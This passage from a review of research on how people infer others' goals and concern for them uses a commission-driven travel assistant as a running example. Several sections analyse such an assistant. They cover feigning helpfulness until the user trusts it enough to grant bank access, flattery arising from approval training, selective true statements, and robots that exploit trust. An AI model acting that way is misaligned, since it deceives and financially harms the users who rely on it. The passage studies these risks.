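These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgments, not how often those judgments are right. The conditions were also unusually good for making such judgments, because participants knew the four possible goals, knew that both agents could see the whole maze, and had nothing at stake. Someone who relies on a travel assistant has none of these advantages. In later experiments, people have also inferred robots' objectives from the robots' actions.

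### Effort and ability

In the formulas above, what an agent gives up matters as much as what the other gains. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) argues that people, from early childhood, assume that agents choose the action with the greatest reward after subtracting its cost. This theory describes how people expect others to choose, so it could be true even if people often choose differently, just as everyday ideas about moving objects are useful without being correct physics.

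In one reviewed experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children realised that the puppet preferred crackers, because it had picked them when distance made no difference. If they had only counted its choices, they would have concluded that it liked both the same.

Children can also infer what an agent is able to do. The researchers put cookies on a low box and crackers on a high one, and two puppets both took the cookies. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and that the other had no preference. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

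Another experiment applied this reasoning to kindness. Two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on its first attempt and another succeed only after several. At first, the toddlers judged the skilled puppet to be nicer. After both puppets refused to help a parent start the toy, the toddlers still preferred to play with the skilled puppet but judged the clumsy one to be nicer. Unlike the skilled puppet, the clumsy one had an excuse, because helping would have been hard for it.

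The worked example gives the same result. If moving costs the agent 1 and it stays put, the probability that it is a helper is 0.05. If moving costs no more than staying, that probability falls to 0.01, and the probability that it is a hinderer rises from 0.51 to 0.65. A capable assistant that fails to mention a cheap fare should therefore arouse more suspicion than a less capable one that does the same.

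Help also reveals less about a helper's goals when the helper is more capable. A friend might spend an evening planning the traveller's route, while an assistant can write the same itinerary in seconds. In the last row of the table, where the move costs nothing extra, helping gets a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.86 when it costs 1. A user who judges a long and careful reply as if a person had worked hard on it would overestimate how much it reveals about the assistant's goals.

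Observers also care whether someone helps consistently. The developmental psychologist Lindsey Powell proposed in 2022 that infants' earliest concept of affiliation is of one individual adopting another's utilities, meaning that it regularly takes on the other's goals and needs as its own. She suggests this could explain why infants pay attention to who imitates whom, since someone who copies an action may have taken on the goal behind it. A clerk who books one trip as asked adopts the traveller's goal only briefly. By Powell's standard, he would count as affiliated with her if he kept adopting her goals across many different matters.

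### Do infants prefer helpers?

Some of the interest in these models came from research on infants. In an experiment published in 2007 by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, infants as young as about six months watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between these two, almost all of the infants reached for the helper, though the sample was small. The result suggested that people judge others by how they treat third parties long before they can talk.

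But the helper and the hinderer differed in other ways. After reaching the top, the climber bounced, which infants may simply have enjoyed watching. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues got infants to prefer the hinderer by having the climber bounce only after its descent. Hamlin later found a preference for the helper even without bouncing. The helper also moved in the same direction as the climber, so infants might have liked it for joining in.

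In 2013, Hamlin and colleagues tried to rule out that last explanation. Ten-month-olds saw a character repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Barriers then blocked both toys. One onlooker removed the barrier in front of the toy the character wanted, and another removed the other barrier. Infants preferred the onlooker who had unblocked the wanted toy, although neither had moved along with the character.

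The hill experiment has not replicated well. For *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories ran a standardised version of it and analysed the choices of 567 infants aged about 5.5 to 10.5 months. About 49 percent chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, and about 56 percent of infants chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

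This is much stronger evidence than the original study, and it makes a robust preference for helpers in the hill display unlikely at that age. It leaves open whether infants recognise helping, because an infant could notice the difference and still reach for either character. It also doesn't cover the experiment with the barriers, which has only been run in one small study. The case for inverse planning in adults is unaffected because it is based on adults' own judgments, but the claim that the ability is present in the first year of life is now considerably weaker.

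### Mistakes and other goals

The softmax rule models every departure from the best action as a random slip, but many real mistakes are errors in planning. Someone who leaves for work without her keys may take every step efficiently and still end up locked out, because she didn't plan to bring them. An observer who allows only for slips might conclude that she never meant to get back in.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that the agent plans a limited number of steps, carries them out and then plans again. The observer then doesn't have to work out the best complete plan for every possible goal, which would be an implausible amount of work for a person except in the simplest cases.

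The researchers tested this on a puzzle in which an agent wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one sequence, the agent picks up a key, sets off, and then turns back for another key it needs. People inferred from the turn which gem the agent wanted. The standard softmax model still assigned a high probability to a different gem, because it treated the walk back as a series of plausible mistakes. In a pilot study with eight people and ten such sequences, the limited planner's inferences correlated with average human judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard model.

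Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, went further by allowing for mistakes in goals, plans and actions. In one of their sequences, the agent uses up a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck at the second. On average, the 18 participants identified the red gem as the agent's goal as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see it would never reach that gem. The standard model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. Across all the gem sequences, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgments.

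In a second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, and 27 participants guessed the intended word. When it produced "paer", people understood that it was trying to spell "pear". The standard model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away. The new model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.86, but the standard model did slightly better on simple slips of action and also did well on planning errors that the agent quickly corrected.

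At the end of the task, the researchers asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two sequences they had seen. When it had, participants noticed 81 percent of the time with the gems and 70 percent with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips of action only 20 percent of the time. People can evidently recover a goal without knowing exactly what went wrong, but that may not be enough to tell whether an assistant booked the wrong flight through poor planning or because of a commission.

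An observer who allows for oversights should also be more forgiving of missed chances to help, but no less impressed by help that involves a real sacrifice. Suppose, in the worked example, that every agent has a 50 percent chance of not noticing that it could move, in which case it stays put. If the agent stays put, the probability that it is a helper is 0.22, compared with 0.05 without oversights. If it moves, the probability is still 0.86, because oversights halve the chance of moving for all three types of agent and so leave the proportions unchanged.

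But she shouldn't excuse every pattern of missed chances. An assistant that overlooks fares at random will sometimes miss the sponsor's flight too. If it misses only fares that pay no commission, carelessness becomes a poor explanation.

### How much depends on the prior

The most serious difficulty for these models is that many combinations of goals and beliefs lead to the same behaviour. In the worked example, the agent's decision depends on its weight multiplied by the gain it *believes* the other will get. An agent with a weight of 2 that expects the other to gain 1 therefore behaves exactly like one with a weight of 1 that expects a gain of 2. Similarly, a caring agent that thinks its help would be useless behaves like an indifferent one.

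An agent with ill will can act the same way as a kind one if it has a false belief. For example, a hinderer with a weight of −1 might wrongly believe that its move will leave the other worse off by 2. Moving is then worth −1 × −2 − 1 = 1 to it, the same as for the helper, and both move 90 percent of the time. Seeing this move, however often, therefore cannot help an observer tell them apart. If she first thought a helper was twenty times as likely as a confused hinderer, she will still think so afterwards. To distinguish them, she would have to find out what the agent believes or watch what it does once it learns the truth.

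Costs and rewards raise a similar problem. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note that an agent may find an action costly but its outcome rewarding, or may enjoy the action and not care about the outcome. A man who carries his neighbour's shopping upstairs may want to help or may want the exercise. The researchers suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for other explanations only when this one fails. This prior seems sensible for a person carrying shopping, but much more doubtful for a software assistant, which produces text at almost no cost to itself.

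The maze experiments mostly used flat priors. Baker and colleagues told participants that every combination of approaching and avoiding was equally likely, and Ullman and colleagues gave all four goals the same probability in their model. This is a reasonable way to isolate what people learn from movements, but it shows little about the beliefs people bring with them, which can matter as much as the movements. If the observer in the worked example begins with probabilities of 0.1 for helping, 0.8 for indifference and 0.1 for hindering, the same move raises the probability of helping only to 0.44, instead of 0.86.

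The experimenters also supplied the list of goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only finite sets of goals, while people pursue endlessly many, and Alanqary and colleagues leave aside how people come up with the possibilities. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal that the observer has never considered, so if it hasn't occurred to the traveller that airlines might pay the site, she will attribute every expensive recommendation to poor searching or to a different idea of what makes a good flight.

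The method can still be useful with flat priors and short lists, because some situations separate the remaining explanations better than others. In the worked example, the observer learned most when the agent had to give something up to help and gained nothing else from it. The traveller learns most in weeks when the best flight for her pays the site no commission. One recommendation of that flight should raise her confidence in the assistant more than many weeks in which the sponsor's flight was also the cheapest.

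## Experiments on how people judge the weight others give to their welfare

In the maze experiments, people judged whether an agent was helping, hindering or pursuing its own goal. In everyday life, they often need to know how much someone cares, because a friend who would lend $50 may refuse to lend $5,000. Psychologists estimate a person's welfare weight, which is how much they value someone else's welfare relative to their own, from their choices between a gain for themselves and a gain for the other person.

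### What one choice reveals

Suppose a chooser can either take x dollars for herself or let a recipient have y dollars. If her welfare weight is w, giving is worth w × y to her and keeping is worth x. She gives when w is greater than x / y and keeps when it is smaller, so each choice puts a lower or an upper limit on w. The amounts in this table come from *Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023).

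| Chooser could take | Recipient could have | What she did | Her welfare weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $31 | Gave | At least 0.39 |
| $2 | $92 | Gave | At least 0.02 |
| $29 | $29 | Gave | At least 1 |
| $1 | $35 | Kept | At most 0.03 |

The $92 gift is the largest, but it reveals little, because almost anyone who isn't hostile would give up $2 for it.

Seeing several of a person's choices narrows the range of weights they could be placing on the recipient's welfare. A chooser who gives up $12 so that the recipient can have $31, but keeps $27 rather than let the recipient have $30, has a weight between 0.39 and 0.9. The best choice to see next would be one like $20 for the chooser or $31 for the recipient, because either answer would rule out about half of that range. People seem to recognize which choices are more informative. In *A computational framework for social valuation inference*,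 Quillien showed participants pairs of dilemmas that another person had faced and asked which decision they would most like to see. On average, participants picked the dilemma that could reveal more about how much that person valued them. Quillien (2023) points out elsewhere that knowing how much someone values you is useful when deciding whom to trust or befriend.

Researchers have usually needed several responses from a person to measure how much weight that person gives to someone else's welfare. The doctoral dissertation *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios* introduces the Lambda Slider, a measure that needs only one response and gave reliable results in three experiments.

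### Predicting a partner from two choices

Quillien and colleagues ran two studies, with 200 American participants in total, to test how well people can estimate the weight a partner gives to their welfare from very little evidence. For each of ten partners in turn, participants saw two choices like those in the table, rated how angry and how grateful they felt, and then gave the probability that the partner had been generous in each of five other choices. They never learned whether their predictions were right, so they couldn't improve by trial and error.

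The researchers compared these predictions with those of an ideal observer, a Bayesian model that makes the best possible use of the two choices. It assumes that partners add some weight times the participant's payoff to their own and mostly choose the better option. In a simplified version, if an observer initially thinks all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, there is a 10 percent chance that a partner would give up $27 for the participant to get $30, because that takes a weight of at least 0.9. After the partner gives up $12 for the participant to get $31, only weights above 0.39 remain possible, and the chance rises to about 16 percent.

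Participants' predictions closely matched the ideal observer's. Predicting from only two choices is a demanding test, because with plenty of evidence many cruder ways of learning would lead to the same predictions. People can evidently judge from a couple of decisions how much a partner values them, and apply that judgment to amounts they haven't seen.

The five generous partners each gave participants $125 in total, at the same total cost to themselves, but they divided it differently over the two choices, which implied different weights on the participants' welfare. A running total of what each partner had given would therefore not be enough to tell these weights apart.

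The five selfish partners also cost the participant the same amount, $35 each, but participants were angrier with those whose choices implied a lower weight on their welfare. Quillien and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who grabs someone's scarf. The owner will be much angrier if she uses it to wipe tomato juice off her face than if she uses it to stop her child's bleeding, although the scarf is stained either way. By the same reasoning, the traveller would be angrier at an assistant that passed over the $600 flight for a $13 commission than at one that had overlooked it.

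Participants knew that their partners in these studies were computer-generated, but the researchers asked them to imagine that each partner was an acquaintance and that the money was real. The results are therefore evidence of how people reason about acquaintances, but provide little evidence of what they would conclude about a computer that made the same choices. Participants whose judgments match the ideal observer's could also still be wrong about real people, who may not choose in the way the model assumes.

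### Several motives at once

A single weight can't represent every reason for being generous. Suppose a chooser picks 3 points each over 5 for herself and 1 for the other player. She may value the other player's points more than her own, or she may not care about them and just dislike being ahead. A choice between 3 points each and a split of 2 for her and 5 for the other player would distinguish these motives. If she valued the other player's points at 1.2 times her own, she would take the unequal split, but if she only disliked being ahead, she would take 3 points each.

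Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, propose a Utility Bayesian Model of how people learn about such motives. They use repeated binary dictator games, in which one player chooses between two divisions of points and the other has no say. The simplest version of the chooser's utility function is

U = V(self) × own payoff + V(other) × other's payoff

For a chooser who values her own payoff, the welfare weight is V(other) / V(self). V(self) can vary too, so the model also covers people who would rather lose. Fuller versions add a dislike of being behind, which the researchers call envy, and a dislike of being ahead, which they call guilt.

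After each choice, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every combination of values on a fine grid, and she carries these beliefs into the next round. Her beliefs stay the same if the two divisions on offer are identical, but can change a lot if the payoffs are very different.

To test the model, Stanley and colleagues had 83 people watch four computer-controlled avatars and predict their choices. One avatar valued both players' payoffs equally, and another valued only its own. A third valued its own gain and the other player's loss equally, and the fourth chose whatever lowered its own payoff. There were only eight combinations of payoff differences, and different avatars often made the same choice, so a single observation rarely identified an avatar.

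The researchers then asked whether people think of partners as belonging to a few types, such as good and evil, or as lying anywhere on a scale. They compared their Utility Bayesian Model with more than 15,000 models that allowed only a handful of types. They scored each model by its total negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to participants' predictions. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811, and the best model with types scored about 8,470.

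If every participant made all 160 predictions, these totals mean that the Utility Bayesian Model gave a typical prediction a probability of about 65 percent, and the best model with types about 53 percent. Always answering 50 percent would have scored roughly 9,200, which is better than the good-versus-evil model's 14,640. Two other models with types that the researchers specified in advance did even worse. The wide search is therefore much better evidence that people's beliefs about a partner are graded than the comparison with these three models.

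The earlier calculation with two kinds of assistant, one that serves the traveller and one that follows the commission, is therefore probably too coarse to describe how people think. But Stanley and colleagues caution that this test covered only two motives and gave participants many observations. People who know less about a partner may well sort partners into types instead.

Stanley and colleagues describe their instructions as neutral, but they don't report whether participants knew that the avatars were programs. If participants took the avatars for people, the experiment is one more study of how people judge people, but if they knew, it would suggest that people readily attribute degrees of concern to software.

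### What strangers want and what people expect

In a second experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight for course credit. They took turns choosing and predicting, and the computer drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, so 625 different games were possible. This variety let researchers compare 526 possible utility functions. The best one had seven parameters, one for each of the four motives and three exponents for how strongly people respond to larger amounts.

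Stanley and colleagues report that the choosers valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. This figure is based on only 30 people and excludes anyone who put a negative weight on the other player's payoff (a third of all choosers) or on their own (11 percent). It is also an average of ratios, so a few people who put almost no weight on the stranger's payoff can raise it a lot. Among the same 30 people, the chooser's own payoff got about three quarters of the combined weight on average, a ratio of three to one. Dividing the average weights of all 73 choosers, 0.68 for their own payoff and 0.05 for the stranger's, gives a ratio of about fourteen to one. People put themselves well ahead of strangers on all of these measures, but the size of the gap depends on the measure.

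The choosers were more considerate than these ratios suggest, because many of them disliked being ahead. The average parameter for guilt (dislike of being ahead) was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for envy (dislike of being behind). Someone with this pattern helps people who have less than she does and stops once they are equal. Players also knew that they might meet again, so some of the help may have been an investment, which would reflect matching incentives more than concern for the other player.

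The experiment also shows what people expect of strangers before seeing them act. Participants correctly expected self-interest to dominate but underestimated how strongly, expecting average weights of 0.46 on the chooser's own payoff and 0.15 on the other player's. They also expected choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead, when choosers actually minded being ahead more. Participants didn't simply project their own motives onto others, since the correlation between their own altruism and the altruism they expected was only 0.03.

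These estimates come from short series of games. In simulations, the researchers recovered altruism well, with a correlation of 0.86 between true and estimated values, but guilt only moderately, at 0.60. The estimates suggest that people's starting beliefs about strangers were broadly right but wrong in some details. There is less reason to expect their beliefs about an assistant to be as accurate, because people have had a lifetime of experience with other people but not with assistants.

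### Considerate choices

Gifts are imperfect evidence of concern for others, because people may give to look generous. In *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023) studied how people choose for themselves when their choice affects what is left for others, which is a less showy sign of concern. For example, a subway rider who leaves a seat free for a pregnant passenger seems to care less about appearances than one who makes a point of offering it.

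In the first experiment, 40 participants saw 24 scenes in which one person, Anna, chose from a box of brownies and cupcakes and another, Ben, got the rest. Each scene specified Anna's favourite treat and what she believed about Ben's taste, and participants rated how much she valued her own preferences and his. As in the maze model, Anna's concern for Ben is the weight she gives to how much she expects him to enjoy what he gets.

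The same choice can look kind or selfish depending on what Anna knows. Suppose she prefers brownies and there are two of each treat. When she didn't know Ben's taste, participants thought she cared about him if she took one of each, but less so if she took both brownies. When she knew that he preferred cupcakes, their judgments reversed. Taking both brownies left each of them with their favourite, and participants inferred that she valued both his preferences and her own. If she took one of each, they thought she didn't care what he liked.

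When Ben's taste is unknown, the model makes one of each the considerate choice only if a second treat of the same kind is less enjoyable than the first. Suppose Ben gets 4 units of enjoyment from his favourite treat and 2 from the other. One of each gives him 6 in total. If a second treat is as good as the first, two of the same kind give him either 8 or 4, which averages 6, so every choice is equally kind. If the second is only three quarters as good, two of the same kind give him 7 or 3.5, which averages 5.25, so one of each is better.

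The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with participants' ratings. In a second version, Anna took her own snacks before a colleague's later shift, and participants had to work out both people's tastes from past purchases. The correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for a model based only on what Anna gave up and 0.01 for one based only on how well Ben did. In a third version, Anna didn't know which colleague would come next, and the correlation was 0.91. People seem to reason the same way about someone's concern for a particular person and their concern for others in general.

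People can also be too generous in these judgments. If Anna likes brownies and Ben likes cupcakes, Anna would take both brownies even if she were completely selfish, so her choice doesn't show whether she cares about Ben or merely wants something different. Participants still gave her credit for caring. The model did too, but much of that credit came from its starting assumptions, which limited the weight on Ben's welfare to between 0 and 1 and so excluded ill will.

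A fourth experiment reversed the task by telling participants how much Anna cared about Ben and asking whether she knew what he liked. When Anna took both of her favourite burgers, participants inferred that she probably knew he preferred the veggie wraps if she was caring, but probably didn't know his taste if she was selfish. The model's predictions again had a correlation of 0.91 with their judgments, but this fell to 0.56 when the model didn't assume that people learn more about the tastes of those they care about.

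This is worrying because people who trust an assistant could explain away evidence against it. If the traveller already believes that her assistant cares about her, she may take the $1,300 recommendation as a sign that it knows of some problem with the cheaper flight. Assuming that caring and knowledge go together could also mislead her, because an assistant may have detailed records of her tastes whether it uses them to serve her or to sell to her. Davis and colleagues leave open whether people also expect manipulative agents to be well informed.

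### When giving more looks worse

In the experiments so far, the observer could see what the chooser had to give. Horner, Btesh and colleagues, in *When giving more makes you look worse*, hid this information in half of the trials. Their 129 participants imagined that another person had won either $20 or $100 in a raffle and given them part of it. They saw the size of the gift and rated how much the giver cared about them.

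When participants knew how much the giver had, they always rated larger gifts higher. But they rated a gift of $25 lower than a gift of $20 when they didn't know. Someone who gives $20 might be giving away everything, but someone who gives $25 must have won $100 and kept $75.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose a gift of $20 implies a weight of 1 if the giver won $20, but only 0.3 if she won $100. An observer who sees the gift and thinks the two prizes are equally likely should estimate her weight at 0.65. A gift of $25 would mean she won $100. If giving $25 out of $100 implies a weight of 0.35, the estimate falls by almost half even though the gift is larger. A Bayesian model that averages over the possible prizes in this way had a correlation of 0.96 with participants' average ratings, and models based only on the size of the gift fit much worse.

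The drop occurs because there were only two possible prizes, so a few extra dollars were enough to reveal that the prize was the larger one. Horner and colleagues don't claim that larger gifts generally look worse. The broader result is that people consider what a gift may have cost the giver even when they can't see that cost.

Participants used background information less well. Some knew that the chance of a $100 prize was 20 percent, and others knew that it was 80 percent. Their ratings were more consistent with chances of about 41 and 61 percent, and the two groups didn't differ reliably in how they rated givers whose prize was hidden. If people treat assistants the same way, telling them how common sponsorship is may change their judgments less than it should.

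### Applying this to an assistant

Horner and colleagues' participants knew that the prize was either $20 or $100, but the traveller usually doesn't know what commissions are possible. Suppose her assistant recommends a $600 flight that pays no commission over a $1,300 flight that does, saving her $700. If the commission is 1 percent, the recommendation costs the site $13 and shows only that the assistant gives her welfare a weight of at least 0.02 relative to the site's income. If the commission is 20 percent, it costs the site $260, and the lower limit rises to 0.37. The same recommendation could therefore cost the site a little or a lot, and in either case the site bears the cost rather than the model.

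Participants in these experiments also had little or nothing to lose from a wrong judgment, because they imagined the money, judged other people's snacks or played for points. They might have been more suspicious if they had been about to hand over access to a bank account.

Even a good estimate of how much weight a partner gives to one's welfare is useful only while the partner stays the same. In the evolutionary simulations in *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, the ability to infer weights evolved only when agents kept the same opponents and the payoffs varied. An assistant can change without its users noticing, as Maier and colleagues suspected of GPT-4o. The traveller may learn from a year of bookings how much weight her assistant gives to her welfare, then find that the site has replaced the model.

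## Judging an agent that gains from being trusted

The agents in the maze experiments had nothing to gain from being trusted. An assistant, or the company that runs it, often gains from trust, because users who trust the assistant give it more bookings, money and access. Such an agent has a reason to act helpfully whatever its goals are, so its helpful actions reveal less about those goals.

Suppose the traveller's assistant ranks flights by commission but recommends the cheap flight 90 percent of the time while she is deciding whether to trust it. An assistant that serves her would recommend it just as often, so these recommendations are no evidence either way, and her confidence that the assistant serves her should stay at 80 percent. But if she still assumes that a commission-driven assistant would recommend the cheap flight only 30 percent of the time, three such recommendations in a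 row raise her confidence to just over 99 percent. By the decision rule, that is enough to give the assistant free use of her bank account. If the probability is really 80 percent, she loses $190 on average by doing so.

The assistant gives up commissions while it keeps up this pose. As in the maze, help reveals most about what an agent wants when the agent gives something up to provide it, but now that loss has to exceed whatever the agent could gain from her trust.

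### Wanting to look helpful

Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Taking others for granted*, model an actor who cares about her own reward, another person's reward and what that person thinks of her. Her utility for an action a is

U(a) = α × R(own) + w × R(other) − δ × D(a)

Here α and w are the weights on her own and the other person's reward, and δ is how much she cares about the impression she makes. D(a) is the distance between what the observer will believe after seeing the action and what the actor would like her to believe. Btesh and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart:

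D = Σ p × ln(p / p*)

The sum runs over everything the observer might believe about the actor. For each possibility, p is the probability the observer will give it and p* is the probability the actor wants her to give it. The observer in this model is naive, since she doesn't suspect the actor is managing her impression.

In an invented example, an agent cares nothing for the observer (w = 0) but wants her to be 90 percent sure that it is a helper. Helping itself lowers its utility by 1, and α and δ are both 1. The observer thinks helpers help 90 percent of the time and selfish agents 30 percent.

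| Observer's confidence beforehand | After the agent helps | After it refuses | What the agent gains in impression by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 56 percent | 6 percent | 1.57 |
| 90 percent | 96 percent | 56 percent | 0.35 |
| 90 percent, and she never changes her mind | 90 percent | 90 percent | 0 |

The agent does better by helping the doubter, because the improved impression is worth more than the 1 it loses by helping, but it does better by letting down the observer who already trusts it. Helping doesn't improve anyone's impression of the agent if nobody can see what it does or if the observer never changes her mind.

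Btesh and colleagues tested these predictions on 99 British and American participants. Each participant played a character on the way to a work meeting, and another character, run by a bot, asked them to deliver an item, such as a letter, to a friend. The longest road led through the friend's village, so the other character would know that the item would arrive, but the participant would miss the meeting. The shortest road got the participant to the meeting on time but showed the other character that the item would not arrive. On a middle road, participants could choose whether to deliver the item, and the other character would never know what they chose.

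The character's facial expression showed how much it trusted the participant. Some characters changed their minds easily, some slowly and some never. The researchers analysed single choices that participants made after practising with each kind. Participants delivered the item about 50 percent of the time when the character already trusted them, compared with 79 percent when its trust was moderate and 77 percent when it was low. They delivered 79 percent of the time to characters who changed their minds easily, 69 percent to those who changed slowly and 63 percent to those who never did. When the character was away and couldn't observe them, they put much more weight on being on time.

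The full model accounted for 62 percent of the variation in participants' choices, compared with 25 percent for a version without the impression term. But many participants took the middle road and delivered the item even though nobody would know, so they weren't only managing impressions.

The model also fitted only about half of the participants well, those who did less for characters that already trusted them. The other half paid more attention to whether they could change a character's mind, and were most selfish towards a distrustful character that never changed its mind.

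The main result may also have a simpler explanation. Under the formula that Btesh and colleagues give for the bot's trust, a refusal left that trust unchanged, so participants could have learned during practice that a happy character stays happy when they let it down. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have taught people which road to take with which character, without any reasoning about beliefs. A partner who took offence at a refusal might have received more letters. Participants also earned a flat fee, so being late did not reduce their pay.

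If the result holds, a trial period is a poor guide to how an agent will behave afterwards. An agent that cares about its impression behaves best while the user still doubts it, but she gives it the most access once she trusts it. This experiment was about people, and a machine need not have anything like δ. But training on users' approval could produce something similar, which may be one reason some assistants flatter their users.

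### Discounting advice

Much of what an assistant provides is advice, which is close to what game theorists call "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no effort to send and commit nobody to anything. According to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), classical theory predicts that such messages carry no information when the speaker's and listener's incentives diverge. In experiments, human speakers reveal more than the theory predicts, even to people they will never meet again. A listener who ignored every speaker with a stake in her decision would therefore miss useful information, so she has to work out how much to discount what each one says.

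Adjusting one's belief in a source to its knowledge and its motives is called vigilance. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, apply inverse planning to it. Their speaker wants the listener to take the action a that maximises

R(joint) = λ × R(listener) + (1 − λ) × R(speaker)

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The corresponding welfare weight is λ / (1 − λ), so a speaker with a λ of 0.5 values the listener's gain as much as his own. The scale excludes ill will, since λ can't be negative.

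The speaker imagines a listener who takes words at face value, and picks the statement that will lead her to the action he prefers. A vigilant listener considers what this speaker would have said if the action were good for her and what he would have said if it were not. She then uses Bayes' rule to infer from his actual statement how likely the action is to be good for her.

Here is a simplified version with invented payoffs. The listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a credit card is good. A good card is worth 1 to her, a poor one 0, and the alternative 0.5. The speaker assumes she will take the card if he recommends it. Any referral bonus is worth 1 to him. He chooses by the softmax rule with a parameter of 10, the value used in Oktar and colleagues' simulations.

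| Speaker | Recommends a good card | Recommends a poor card | Listener's confidence after a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (λ = 0.8), no bonus | 98 percent | 2 percent | 98 percent |
| Friend, with bonus | over 99 percent | 12 percent | 89 percent |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2), no bonus | 73 percent | 27 percent | 73 percent |
| Stranger, with bonus | over 99 percent | over 99 percent | 50 percent |

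The stranger with a bonus would recommend the card whether or not it was good, so she learns nothing from his recommendation. In the researchers' simulations, the listener likewise ignores testimony when λ is 0. She keeps her original belief rather than believing the opposite of what she is told.

Oktar and colleagues then asked 77 American adults to imagine that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card. Participants rated the card on a seven-point scale, and rated it again after learning that the recommender would receive no bonus, $10, $100 or $1,000. They rated the card higher when the recommender was closer to them, and lower as the bonus rose. The regression coefficient for the bonus was −0.23, a modest effect if it measures the change from one bonus level to the next. The bonus also made less difference when the recommender seemed more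 altruistic, as the model predicts, though this effect was small.

The experiment doesn't show that people ever ignore advice entirely, because nobody in it had to be purely selfish. For the stranger, ratings fell below the neutral midpoint. Participants seem to have considered that the card might be bad for them, perhaps because they wondered why anyone would pay $1,000 to promote a good one. The simulations could not produce this result because they treated the speaker's and listener's rewards as unrelated.

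### When the adviser's gain is also the listener's

A follow-up, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), used the same design with 626 participants and added estate agents recommending houses and doctors recommending medicines. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at between 0.94 and 0.99. But a crude rule, subtracting the adviser's incentive from their benevolence, explained essentially the same share of the variation, about 32 percent. So this experiment alone can't show that people reason about what the speaker would have said.

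A second experiment, with 555 participants, could distinguish the Bayesian model from the crude rule because it tied the adviser's gain to the listener's. For example, the card company split the referral bonus equally between them. The crude rule still predicts that a larger bonus makes people more suspicious, but participants trusted the recommendation more when the bonus was larger. In all three settings, the Bayesian model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96, while the crude rule's predictions correlated negatively. People may still switch between simple rules, subtracting the incentive in one setting and adding it in another, but they would have to understand the setting to know which rule to use.

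People don't insist that an adviser care about them. A selfish adviser can be worth listening to if he profits only when the listener does. The model represents concern for the listener by λ and matching incentives by a separate correlation between the two parties' rewards, and participants responded to both.

However, the researchers made the incentives unusually clear. They explained the shared rewards twice, asked participants whether the adviser's gain would benefit them, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand that it would. The traveller often has to guess who pays her assistant and how much. In the table above, a listener who reasons perfectly but doesn't know about the stranger's bonus would still be too trusting, putting the chance that the card is good at 73 percent instead of the correct 50 percent.

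### Misleading people with the truth

An adviser can mislead people without lying. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. In their simulations, a credulous listener, which assumes that speakers want to inform it, learns quickly from cooperative speakers but is easy to mislead. A vigilant listener learns more slowly but gets closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade.

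The vigilant listener does this by considering what the speaker could have said instead. If most patients had improved, the investigator would have said "most", so "some" suggests that most did not. Similarly, if an assistant praises the legroom on the $1,300 flight but never mentions the fare, the traveller can suspect that the fare is not one of the flight's advantages.

These results come from simulated listeners, so they show that the defence can work but not that people use it. There is better evidence that people mislead others with true statements. In the experiments reported in *Generics and Quantified Generalizations*, speakers in cooperative or neutral settings chose general statements that gave a roughly accurate impression of how common something was. When their goals conflicted with the listener's, they chose statements that were strictly true but likely to mislead.

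A listener's existing knowledge limits how far a speaker can mislead them. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) builds this limit into a formal model of persuasion, and notes that propagandists rarely invent whole stories and more often distort fragments of existing information. The traveller can look up the cheaper fare, so an assistant can't easily deny that it exists. It can more easily mislead her about things she can't check, such as how likely she is to miss a short connection.

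### Robots that mislead by their actions

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) examines a similar problem with movements instead of words. The robot knows the person's objective, but the person must infer the robot's objective from what it does. A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as it would if she already knew its objective, so she learns whatever objective its actions convey, which may not be its real one.

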